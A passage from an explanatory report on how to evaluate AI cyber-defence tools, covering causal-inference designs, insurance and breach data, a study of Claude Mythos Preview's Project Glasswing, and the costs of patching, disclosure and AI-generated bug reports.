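Most organisations choose their own security tools, so evaluators often can't decide who gets one. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that got the tool with the change in a group that didn't. Suppose compromised accounts fall from 12 to 8 per 1,000 staff at companies that bought an AI tool, and from 10 to 9 at similar companies that didn't. The estimated effect is a reduction of 3 per 1,000, because the rate fell by 4 among buyers and by 1 among the others.

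The method allows the two groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that they would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Evaluators can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years. If they were, the assumption is more plausible, but something else may still have changed at the same time as the purchase, such as the head of security. The method also needs enough treated organisations, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of firms with early access to Mythos Preview, has only 13.

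Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, used difference-in-differences on live data from 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot and 88 similar ones that had not. Adopters took 30.13% less time to resolve security incidents in the third month. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and there was no clear effect in the first two months. The main analysis left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably include many of the most serious ones. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that a security team might adopt Copilot because its budget has grown, so extra staff could explain the improvement. They also expect the organisations that gain most to be the ones that buy it, so the result would overstate the benefit to everyone else.

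Synthetic control is useful when only one large unit gets the tool. Suppose a country gives all its local governments an AI scanner. Researchers can build a weighted average of other countries that closely matches that country's past incident rate, then see whether the two rates diverge after the scanner arrives. They assume the weights would have kept matching without the scanner. To test this, they repeat the analysis as if each of the other countries had received the scanner. If the real gap is the largest of 20, a gap that extreme would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The method works poorly if the countries record incidents differently.

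An interrupted time series has no comparison group. A company extends its earlier trend in incidents and attributes any departure from it after the tool arrives to the tool. This assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, which is rarely a safe assumption in security. The company can check an outcome that the tool should not affect, such as the number of lost laptops. If that falls too, something else probably changed, perhaps the way staff report problems. The error can be large. Without a control group, the emails in the 2016 website experiment would have appeared to fix ten times as many WordPress sites as they did.

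The weakest design compares organisations with and without a tool at a single point in time. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations that found fewer incidents at those that spent more time on security training. This result is hard to reconcile with the small effects in the randomised trials, unless the Korean training was much better or careful organisations do more training.

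A useless tool can look effective if well-run companies are more likely to own it. Suppose 500 well-run companies each have a 1% chance of an incident per year, and 80% of them own a tool that does nothing. Another 500 badly run companies each have a 5% chance, and 20% of them own it. We would expect nine incidents among the 500 owners (1.8%) and 21 among the 500 others (4.2%), so companies without the tool would appear 2.3 times as likely to have an incident. Comparing well-run companies only with each other would remove this false effect, but evaluators would need a good measure of how well a company is run.

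### What insurance claims show

Insurance brokers have some of the best data for this kind of comparison, because they know which customers say they have a given defence and which later make a claim. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched customers' answers to a security questionnaire with one year of US claims and reported incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each defence, it calculated

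signal strength = P(incident | defence absent) ÷ P(incident | defence present)

The highest ratio, 5.58, was for automated hardening, software that enforces secure settings across a company's computers. In its press release, Marsh McLennan (2023) described companies with hardening as "nearly six times less likely" to have an incident.

That reading is too strong, because about 96% of the companies already had automated hardening and the ratio depends on the unusual 4% that did not. In a sample of 1,000 companies, with a 2% incident rate among those with hardening, the ratio would depend on four or five incidents among the 40 companies without it. A company without such a basic tool probably has other weaknesses too, but Marsh McLennan considered each defence in isolation.

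Some other ratios are also hard to interpret as effects. Requiring a second proof of identity for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which taken literally means it made incidents more likely. Marsh McLennan interprets this as no discernible effect, but treats ratios above 1 as evidence that a defence works. Patching high-severity flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, but patching the even more serious critical flaws within a week had a ratio of only 1.57. Chance and differences between companies are more plausible explanations for this pattern than the defences themselves.

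The broker's later numbers are smaller. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, a 2025 press release, reports that companies that regularly rehearse their breach response are 13% less likely to suffer a significant incident. It is surprising that rehearsals would prevent incidents, since they mainly help after an attacker has got in. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages good security habits and stronger defences, but it is at least as likely that companies with good habits and strong defences are the ones that rehearse.

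Marsh McLennan earns money by arranging insurance and advising companies on risk, so it benefits if customers believe the recommended defences work. The data may still be right, but outsiders cannot check it because the dataset is private. The questionnaires are another weakness. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, interviewed nine UK underwriters and found that eight relied on forms applicants filled in themselves and only one used on-site audits. Discounts for good security can reach 25% of the premium, which gives applicants a reason to exaggerate.

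Insurers could produce much stronger evidence about AI defence tools by offering a tool to a random half of interested customers and comparing the two halves' claims. Without randomising, they could compare the change in each customer's claims after adoption with the change over the same period among similar customers without the tool.

### Gaps in the incident data

All of these designs need a record of incidents, and each of the usual sources leaves something out.

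| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Incidents that policyholders report, often with the cost | Uninsured organisations, and losses too small to claim |
| Public breach notices | Exposure of personal data | Attacks that shut down systems without exposing personal data |
| Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers have used | The number of victims and their losses |
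| Mandatory incident reports | Serious incidents at organisations that the law covers | Incidents that nobody detects, and organisations outside the law |

In 2021, 17 of 54 US states and territories did not require companies to notify the attorney general of a breach, and seven others required it only for breaches affecting more than 1,000 residents (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023, *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*). Commercial databases combine breach notices with news reports and other sources, so their totals can rise because a state passes a new law or journalists pay more attention to breaches.

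Avanzi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using official notices from eight states with known rules. They also found the delay between a breach and its notice was growing, which can make recent years look safer than they were. Suppose 100 breaches occur every year. If companies used to report 80 of them within 12 months and now report 60, a count at 12 months will show a 25% fall. A company that had just sold an AI tool across the industry could wrongly credit the tool for that fall. After estimating the breaches that companies had not yet reported, Avanzi and colleagues found that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

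Mandatory reporting should eventually provide better data in the United States. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a pending rule will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed the September target and was still awaiting White House review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Reporting under the act remains voluntary until the rule takes effect.

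The European Union's NIS2 directive already places similar reporting duties on important organisations, which must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to report flaws under active attack from September 11, 2026. Recorded incidents usually jump when such duties begin, so an evaluation that spans the start date needs a comparison group under the same rules.

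Better detection creates the same problem inside a single organisation. The number of recorded incidents is the number that occur multiplied by the share that someone detects and reports. Suppose a company suffers 100 intrusions a year and detects 40% of them, so it records 40. An AI tool then cuts intrusions to 70 and raises detection to 80%. The company now records 56 intrusions, a 40% increase, even though the actual number has fallen by 30%.

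One solution is to count only events that are hard to miss, such as a ransomware shutdown or a stolen payment. Another is to have an outside firm look for the same signs of intrusion in both groups, for instance by searching criminal markets for employees' passwords. A company can also measure its own detection rate by planting simulated intrusions. Suppose its staff catch 40% of them before the tool arrives and 80% afterwards. If the company recorded 40 real incidents in the first year and 56 in the second, dividing by those rates gives true totals of 100 and 70. This works only if the simulated intrusions are about as hard to detect as real ones.

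## Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

Project Glasswing was a natural experiment, meaning that some organisations received a treatment and others did not, without any researcher arranging it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of large US organisations, while companies in China and Russia could not get it. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London studied the results in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which gets closer to measuring prevented attacks than any of the AI tool trials described above.

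Anthropic decided who got access. This avoids one weakness of the Security Copilot study, in which organisations chose whether to adopt the tool. But Anthropic picked companies whose software much of the world depends on, rather than choosing at random, so the results may not apply to a hospital or a small software firm.

### The treated firms and the two comparison groups

The 13 members of the treated group are the twelve launch partners (including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself) and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms with at least one published flaw since January 2024. In September 2025, seven months before the launch, Anthropic barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from its models, and none of them could join later.

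These firms had AI tools of their own. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The study therefore estimates what a much stronger model adds for firms that already have weaker ones, not the value of AI compared with no AI.

The second comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, among them Oracle, Intel, Adobe and five big banks. They resemble the treated firms more closely, but Mosk can use them only until May 2026, because Anthropic added about 150 organisations on June 2 without naming them. Some of the 26 may have had the model even earlier, because Anthropic also gave access at launch to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. Any overlap would make the estimated effect too small.

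### The regression and its checks

Mosk uses difference-in-differences. For firm *i* in month *t*, the regression is

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × *D*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

*N* is the number of newly published flaws in the firm's products. αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing more flaws than Cisco, and δₜ accounts for anything that affects all firms in the same month. *D* is 1 once a Glasswing firm has access and 0 otherwise, and ε is what remains unexplained. β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the other firms' did. The logarithm makes this a comparison of proportional growth, which makes sense because the average Glasswing firm published 29 flaws a month before the launch and the average Chinese firm published 0.6.

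From October 2025 to September 2026, β was 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19), or about 36 more per firm each month. This estimate weights every firm equally, even though Google went from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 after June, while the Linux Foundation barely changed. A Poisson regression, which models the counts directly and gives large firms more weight, gives an increase of about 210%.

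An event study estimates the gap for each month relative to February 2026. If the Glasswing firms had already been pulling away before they got the model, the estimates for earlier months would show it. They lie between −0.48 and 0.03, and none is statistically significant. The gap rises to 0.36 in March, when the launch partners were already using the model. It is 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of official access and between 0.48 and 1.06 after that.

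Mosk also ran a placebo test to check whether the method finds effects where there are none. With a false launch date of April 2025, the estimate was −0.034, close to zero.

A separate problem is that the usual formulas can overstate an estimate's precision when only 13 firms are treated. The Ibragimov–Müller test avoids this by estimating the effect separately for each Glasswing firm and treating the 13 results as the whole sample. Their average is 0.785, with a *p*-value of 0.002 and a 95% interval equivalent to an increase of 40% to 240%. The result does not depend on any single company. The estimate falls most when Google is left out, to 0.691.

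The estimate against the 26 non-Chinese firms is only 0.339, or about 40%. Much of the difference probably comes from the shorter period, because this comparison covers only April and May. In the event study, the gap with the Chinese firms averaged a similar 0.38 over the first two months. The evidence for the larger rise after June comes only from the comparison with Chinese firms. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and opened a similar programme for trusted partners on May 7. Chinese firms could not use OpenAI's models either, so the 120% may include the effect of several American models.

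When Mosk adds a separate term for Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, the estimate for Mythos Preview falls from 0.784 to 0.486. The lower estimate corresponds to an increase of about 63%. This correction may be too large, because the Opus term also captures the rise in March, when partners already had Mythos.

Chinese law is another possible source of error. Since 2021 it has required vendors to report flaws to the government within two days and has forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in spring 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. The records show no such fall. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 flaws in their own products per month, up from 46, and independent bodies that do not need the vendors' cooperation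 published 123, up from 99. But public data cannot reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

The difference in size is a bigger problem. The regression adds one to each count because zero has no logarithm, and this understates growth at small firms. A 50% rise adds 0.39 to the measure for a firm that goes from 30 flaws to 45, but only 0.29 for a firm that goes from two to three. A worldwide surge in finding flaws could therefore be partly mistaken for an effect of Glasswing. This distortion is unlikely to explain most of the result, because the Poisson regression avoids it and gives a larger effect. Using only the 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name, which are bigger, also still gives an increase of about 90%.

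### Whether the extra flaws mattered, and who found them

A company could double its disclosures by publishing trivial flaws, so Mosk ran the same regression for different types of flaw. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those with an above-median score for the damage they allow, rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without an account roughly doubled. So did disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, even though AI systems have mostly been known for finding bugs that crash a program.

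The Glasswing firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports either. A CVE record shows when someone reserved its number and when the flaw became public. The median gap between those dates fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. The gap is weaker evidence of when a company found a flaw, because a company that reserves the number only when its fix is ready would also have a short gap.

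It is less clear how much of the rise came from Mythos. Before getting access, the average Glasswing firm published four flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, it published 32. But reports from outsiders also tripled, from 18 to 54 a month. By these raw counts, internal finds account for about a third of the increase and outside reports for about 40%. It is unknown who found the rest. Most outsiders had no access to Mythos, so the model cannot directly explain their reports. They may have used public AI tools or searched harder because of the publicity.

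Epoch AI (2026) found a similar surge at 21 large vendors and open-source projects, some of them Glasswing firms. These vendors and projects published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI warns that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the increase. The rise in internal finds is therefore better evidence of the model's effect than the rise in all disclosures.

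### Fixing speed at vendors and in open source

Twice as many flaws might have slowed repairs. Mosk tested this with 658 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates. Before they had access, Glasswing vendors typically took about 110 days to fix a reported flaw. Afterwards, they did not become slower relative to other vendors, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

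Fixes next go to Linux distributions, such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package software and pass the fixes on to users. Their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw stayed at one day. The share fixed within 90 days was 83% before access, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points. The estimates are less precise for flaws that took longer than a day. The average time among fixed flaws may have risen by 40%, though the data are also consistent with it having more than doubled.

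These results cover vendors' own products, so they do not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's record in open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers and where maintainers had patched only 12.4% of reported flaws by November. VulnCheck found an average of 63 CVEs a month that credit Anthropic, whereas Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Most of the fixes from Glasswing are probably in vendors' products, which Anthropic's open-source count does not include.

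The calculations also differ. Anthropic divides patches by all the flaws it has reported, so an unfixed flaw lowers the rate. The Zero Day Initiative publishes its advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix, so Mosk's data excludes flaws that are still open. Unfixed flaws could therefore accumulate while vendors repair the flaws in that data as quickly as ever.

There is some reason to suspect a backlog of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, most of them not yet disclosed. Publishing them all at 470 extra disclosures a month would take about 21 months. Some may be in internal systems or cloud services, which a company can repair without public notice. The study also has no data on whether users installed the fixes, so it cannot show how many systems became safer.

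### A lower share of exploited flaws without fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. In the study, this share fell after the launch by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share used within three months had been 1.9%, and it also fell by about two thirds relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms.

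But the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably. The Glasswing firms as a group published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. That is about 0.5 per firm. (The paper also gives a rate of 0.23 per firm, but this appears to be an average that includes the comparison firms.)

The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall even when the number they use stays the same. Suppose a group of firms publishes 300 flaws a month and attackers use six of them. If the firms then get an AI system and publish 600, and attackers still use six, the share falls from 2% to 1%.

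| | Flaws published | Used by attackers | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |
| After, if attackers wanted none of the extra flaws | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |
| After, if two of the extra flaws would otherwise have been used in attacks that month | 600 | 4 | 0.7% |

In the second row, the share of flaws exploited has halved, but the number has not fallen and nobody is safer, at least so far. Mosk calls this dilution. The third row is pre-emption, in which defenders find and fix flaws that attackers would have used, so the number falls too. In the Glasswing data only the share fell, so the study shows dilution and leaves pre-emption unproven. As its abstract correctly says, AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", but attackers might never have exploited most of those flaws.

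Dilution is almost automatic for zero-days because of how people discover flaws. Investigators often learn of a zero-day by catching someone using it, while an AI system that reads code finds flaws without needing to catch anyone using them. Adding thousands of flaws from code scanning will therefore lower the proportion that attackers were already using, even if attackers don't change their behavior. Mosk adjusts for the type and severity of each flaw but cannot adjust for how it was found.

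Across all software, the number of published flaws has also grown faster than the number newly exploited. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), newly exploited flaws were equivalent to 1.9% of published CVEs in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% a year later. Epoch AI's monthly totals add up to about 23,600 and 34,900 CVEs for those periods. The number of newly exploited flaws therefore rose from roughly 450 to 495, while the share fell by a quarter.

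The extra Glasswing flaws had about the same predicted chances of attack (EPSS scores) as earlier flaws. The number with public attack code rose by about two thirds compared with the non-Chinese firms. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws from a growing supply. If so, fixing one more flaw prevents little harm while attackers have plenty of equally good ones. But early EPSS scores depend largely on a flaw's characteristics, so they may be too high for flaws of this kind.

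The Chinese firms are a poor comparison for attacks, because researchers notice attacks on their products much later. Among exploited flaws published before the launch, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 175 days for Chinese firms and zero for Glasswing firms. Many of the Chinese firms' exploited flaws are in home routers and cameras. The US government's catalogue lists only 6% of the Chinese firms' exploited flaws, compared with 72% of the Glasswing firms'. In the main study period, only eight flaws in the Chinese firms' products had evidence of an attack within three months. Mosk therefore uses the non-Chinese firms to estimate changes in the number of exploited flaws.

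### How large an effect the data could hide

"No detectable change" covers a wide range here. These are the estimated changes in the number of exploited flaws relative to the non-Chinese firms, converted to percentages from the coefficients in Mosk's appendix.

| Outcome | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Used within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Used within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
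| Zero-day exploitation | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| N-day exploitation within three months | −20% | −78% to +191% |

The paper says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. This is right for the three-month count and for zero-days, but not for the other two rows. The best estimate for the three-month count is a fall of about a third, which would be a large benefit if real. With so few treated firms, the true intervals may be even wider.

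The intervals are wide because the comparison with the non-Chinese firms ends in May, so it includes only two months of flaws published after the launch. The Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month, or about eight in two months. If the model prevented a quarter of them, the number would fall to six, but six or fewer would occur about 31% of the time even if the model had no effect.

Pre-emption would also take time to appear. Before the launch, attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Finding flaws in April mainly stops attacks that someone would have developed later, perhaps in 2027. To allow for this, Mosk uses fixed windows of one to three months, so anyone can add longer ones as new data arrive without changing the design.

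*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory model of when to release such AI systems, suggests what size of effect to look for. In its calibration for Mythos Preview, the best policy is to give defenders exclusive access for about 168 days, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. This reduction of about a fifth depends on the model's assumptions, but it lies well inside most of the intervals above, so the Glasswing data are compatible with both the model and no benefit.

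More months of data would help only slowly. Even if we knew that attackers would have used exactly 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' new flaws a month without Mythos, we would need about 28 months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth. By then, few firms outside China are likely to lack a comparable model.

The row for n-day attacks is the least certain and perhaps the most important. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase more to faster use of published flaws than to new zero-days (Greig (2026), in *Google*). Part of the total could reflect better detection. But if attackers are shifting towards flaws that are already public, a programme that publishes many more of them needs good evidence on n-day attacks, and an interval from −78% to +191% is too wide to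 provide it.

### Where outside researchers went

Glasswing also affected outside researchers who never had the model. Large vendors pay them for each valid flaw they report, and these researchers now had to compete with security teams that had Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. He calculated what share of the flaws each researcher found that year were in the Glasswing firms' code, then compared researchers with high and low shares.

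Mosk estimates that researchers whose 2024 finds were all in Glasswing code cut their reports there by 57% once the programme began, compared with researchers who had found nothing in it. Their finds in other non-Chinese vendors' code grew by a factor of about two and a half, and they were no more likely to stop reporting. If this spillover is real, vendors without the model received some of Glasswing's benefit. The spillover would also have somewhat affected the non-Chinese comparison firms, making Glasswing's effect on disclosures look smaller than it was.

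The percentages make the move look larger than it was. The 981 researchers in the study had done more than half of their 2024 work on Glasswing code, but before the launch they reported an average of only 0.078 flaws each per month there. A fall of 57% is about one report fewer per person every two years, or roughly 43 a month across the group. The Glasswing firms did not run short of outside help, because total outside reports on Glasswing code rose from about 230 to 700 a month, mostly due to people who had no credited flaws in 2024.

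It is also unclear whether the researchers who moved found more flaws in total. They had reported only 0.020 flaws a month in other vendors' code, so multiplying that rate by two and a half adds fewer reports than they lost on Glasswing code. A direct estimate of their total output shows an increase, but the increase is significant only at the 10% level.

Some of the fall may be unrelated to Mythos. A researcher who found many Microsoft flaws in 2024 may have had an unusually good year and would probably have found fewer later anyway. Mosk tried to limit this by measuring each person's history in 2024 and starting the comparison in January 2025. But these researchers' reports on Glasswing code were already falling gradually during 2025, before anyone had the model. The data also include only credited flaws, so a researcher who searched Apple's code for months without finding anything would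 look the same as one who had stopped searching it.

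## Subtracting the harm that defensive work causes or moves elsewhere

The Glasswing data are too sparse to show whether publishing so many more flaws led to more attacks on people who had not yet patched. Any such attacks would count against the programme, as would outages from faulty patches, maintainers' time lost to useless reports, and attacks that moved to another victim.

Which of these harms an evaluator still has to subtract depends on how they estimated the benefit. The value of a single fix, *H*, covers only the attacks that the fix prevents, so every deduction applies. If a trial compares total losses at hospitals with and without a tool, the losses at the hospitals with the tool already include any outages it caused there, so subtracting those outages would count them twice. The trial still does not measure harm to anyone outside the treated group, such as volunteers who maintain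 the software or clinics that attackers target instead.

### Attacks that follow a published fix

A published fix helps attackers find the flaw, which endangers anyone who has not installed the fix. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using language models to work backwards from patches.

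Let *q* be the chance that publishing a fix leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and *B* the share of systems that have the fix when that attack begins. With the earlier symbols, the net value of a fix is

[*p* × *A* − *q* × (1 − *B*)] × *N* × *c* × *L*

In the earlier example, *p* was 2.2%, *A* was 60%, and an attack on all the unpatched servers would have cost $2 million, so the fix was worth about $27,000 before deductions. If attackers strike when only 10% of servers have the fix, publishing it does more harm than good when *q* is above 1.5%. That threshold falls to only about 0.1% if *p* is nearer the low estimate of one or two flaws per 1,000 fixes.

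Attackers use roughly 1% of published flaws, but *q* is lower because some of those attacks would have happened anyway. *q* may be lower still for each additional published flaw if attackers have limited capacity and would otherwise have used a different one. But an attack that uses a published flaw may reach more victims than one that uses a secret flaw, because more attackers know about the published flaw.

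Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to measure directly how publishing software flaws affects attacks. They recorded attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine roughly week-long periods between November 2002 and December 2003. They tracked 328 randomly chosen flaws, 44 of which attackers tried to exploit, and compared how attacks changed for secret, published and patched flaws.

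By this method, publishing a secret flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which is what most AI bug-finding programmes aim for, added 0.25, with a standard error of 0.20. That last estimate is weak because almost all of it comes from one interval, when attacks on secret flaws fell by 2.27 a day and attacks on patched flaws barely changed. The average over the other seven intervals is close to zero.

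A second method, which compares each flaw with itself over time, gives a clearer increase of 0.28 attacks a day for patching a secret flaw. But it also implies that patching a public flaw increases attacks, the opposite of the first result. The timing is more suggestive, because the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch and 40 days when there was not, as we would expect if patches help attackers. The study is good evidence that attackers respond to disclosure, but we can't use it to estimate *q* in 2026.

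A later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws whose details became public at once with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. It reports that immediate public disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, attacks came earlier but their total volume did not change. Earlier attacks can still do more damage, because fewer people have installed the fix.

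Attacks now often begin within days of a flaw's disclosure. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited high- and critical-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that, of 332 exploited flaws, 36% were attacked within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* describes an attacker who needed nine hours to turn a disclosure into a working attack.

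Patching is much slower. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be under attack (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data are from February 2026, so the figure may have changed.

*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a much longer delay among 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and 47% took more than a year. Confirmation can come long after the first attack, which probably explains part of the difference. But old flaws clearly remain useful to attackers, so an evaluator who counts only the first month after a patch will miss some of the harm.

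None of these delays measures *q*. An attack on the day of publication may have prompted the vendor to disclose the flaw. A vendor could measure part of *q* by publishing the technical details of each fix after either 30 or 45 days, chosen at random, then comparing attacks on decoy computers that run the unpatched software.

### Outages and the cost of patching

A patch can also break the system it is meant to protect. A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this risk, but only one was reportedly linked to security patching. The stated causes below come from Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

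| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, traced to a defect in a network fix | Unknown, because Microsoft has not said what the fix was for |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction | None reported |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems | None reported |
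| November 17 | Apple | An internal update | Unknown |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | Routine maintenance, according to the agency | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, said some systems had failed to restart after urgent patches to PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI had helped find the PHP flaws the month before. Clayton's account and the agency's could both be true if staff installed the patches during planned maintenance. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own.

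The cluster of outages in a year of heavy patching is weak evidence that hurried patching is breaking things, though the mechanism is plausible. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) treats the cluster as a sign of this, and former security officials give a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026) blames decades of neglected systems and underinvestment.

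A company can estimate this deduction from its own records by comparing the failure rate of urgent patches with that of ordinary ones. Suppose it normally installs 2,000 patches a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage, so it expects two outages. AI findings raise the number of patches to 3,000, and the hurry raises the failure rate to one in 500. It now expects six outages, and the extra four count against the AI system. Testing patches on a few machines first would reduce outages but leave the other machines exposed for longer.

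Labour is another cost. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the bank brought in 1,000 contractors to help fix flaws that Mythos had found. They joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff. The bank's chief executive put the cost at more than $200 million, but *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade report, says the total includes work to meet anti-money-laundering orders. The bank did not give separate figures. If each contractor costs $50,000 a quarter, the 1,000 contractors would account for about $50 million of the total.

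The chief executive expects the cost to fall. *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt* (Neely, 2026) suggests that the bank may be clearing a long backlog, in which case it would have had to do some of this spending eventually. Only the additional cost, plus the cost of doing the work sooner, belongs in the calculation. Wages are a cost rather than a harm, so subtracting them separately, after estimating the net harm avoided, is clearer.

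### Reports that waste maintainers' time

Sending a false report takes almost no effort, but a maintainer has to investigate it. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects such as Kubernetes, says evaluating each one can take hours to days. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were using the same tools to find the same flaws.

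The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, hoped this would discourage worthless AI-written submissions. By April 2026, Stenberg said such submissions were no longer a problem, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The project was receiving more and better reports, and a larger share proved to be real vulnerabilities than in 2024. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI models were also improving. Stenberg warned that a large number of good reports would overload maintainers even more, since each one requires a fix.

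Curl's later experience with Anthropic gives a rough idea of the cost. If each of the 25 reports that curl had judged by November took six hours to assess, the project spent 150 hours, or 25 hours for each of the six vulnerabilities it accepted. At $100 an hour, that is $2,500 per vulnerability, which is cheap only if attackers would have used the flaw.

The larger loss may be the work that maintainers put off. Security researcher Shubham Shah says organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports and some experienced researchers may stop submitting them. An evaluator could compare how long a project takes to answer other people's reports before and after AI reports begin to arrive, using similar projects that receive few AI reports as a control. Multiplying the added delay in days by the number of exposed systems gives the extra exposure in system-days.

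Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Doing so protects their time but leaves real flaws open for longer, so a better remedy is to send fewer useless reports. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of the attack, and Torvalds wants people to send a patch as well. Both measures move work from the maintainer to the person who ran the AI system. The pressure on maintainers may also be easing, since Hendrix and Faler list a November report that Torvalds saw signs the flood of reports had peaked.

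### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Displacement happens when attackers respond to a defence by choosing another victim or method, or by waiting. A ransomware gang that can't get into one hospital may try the next. The opposite, diffusion of benefits, happens when a defence also protects people who don't have it. Attackers who don't know which hospitals have the defence may avoid all of them, or a hospital's AI system may find a flaw in a software library that thousands of other organisations use.

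The best evidence comes from ordinary crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall estimate, displacement to other places tended to be smaller than the original benefit.

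These results are a good reason not to assume that all prevented attacks move elsewhere. But a cyberattacker can switch to a company in another country within minutes, while a burglar has to travel to another street. Displacement could therefore be more common online, and harder to see because the new victim could be anywhere.

Displacement is especially misleading when attacks move to the comparison group. Suppose 500 hospitals have a tool, 500 don't, and each group would normally suffer 50 attacks a year. The tool stops 20 attacks on the hospitals that have it.

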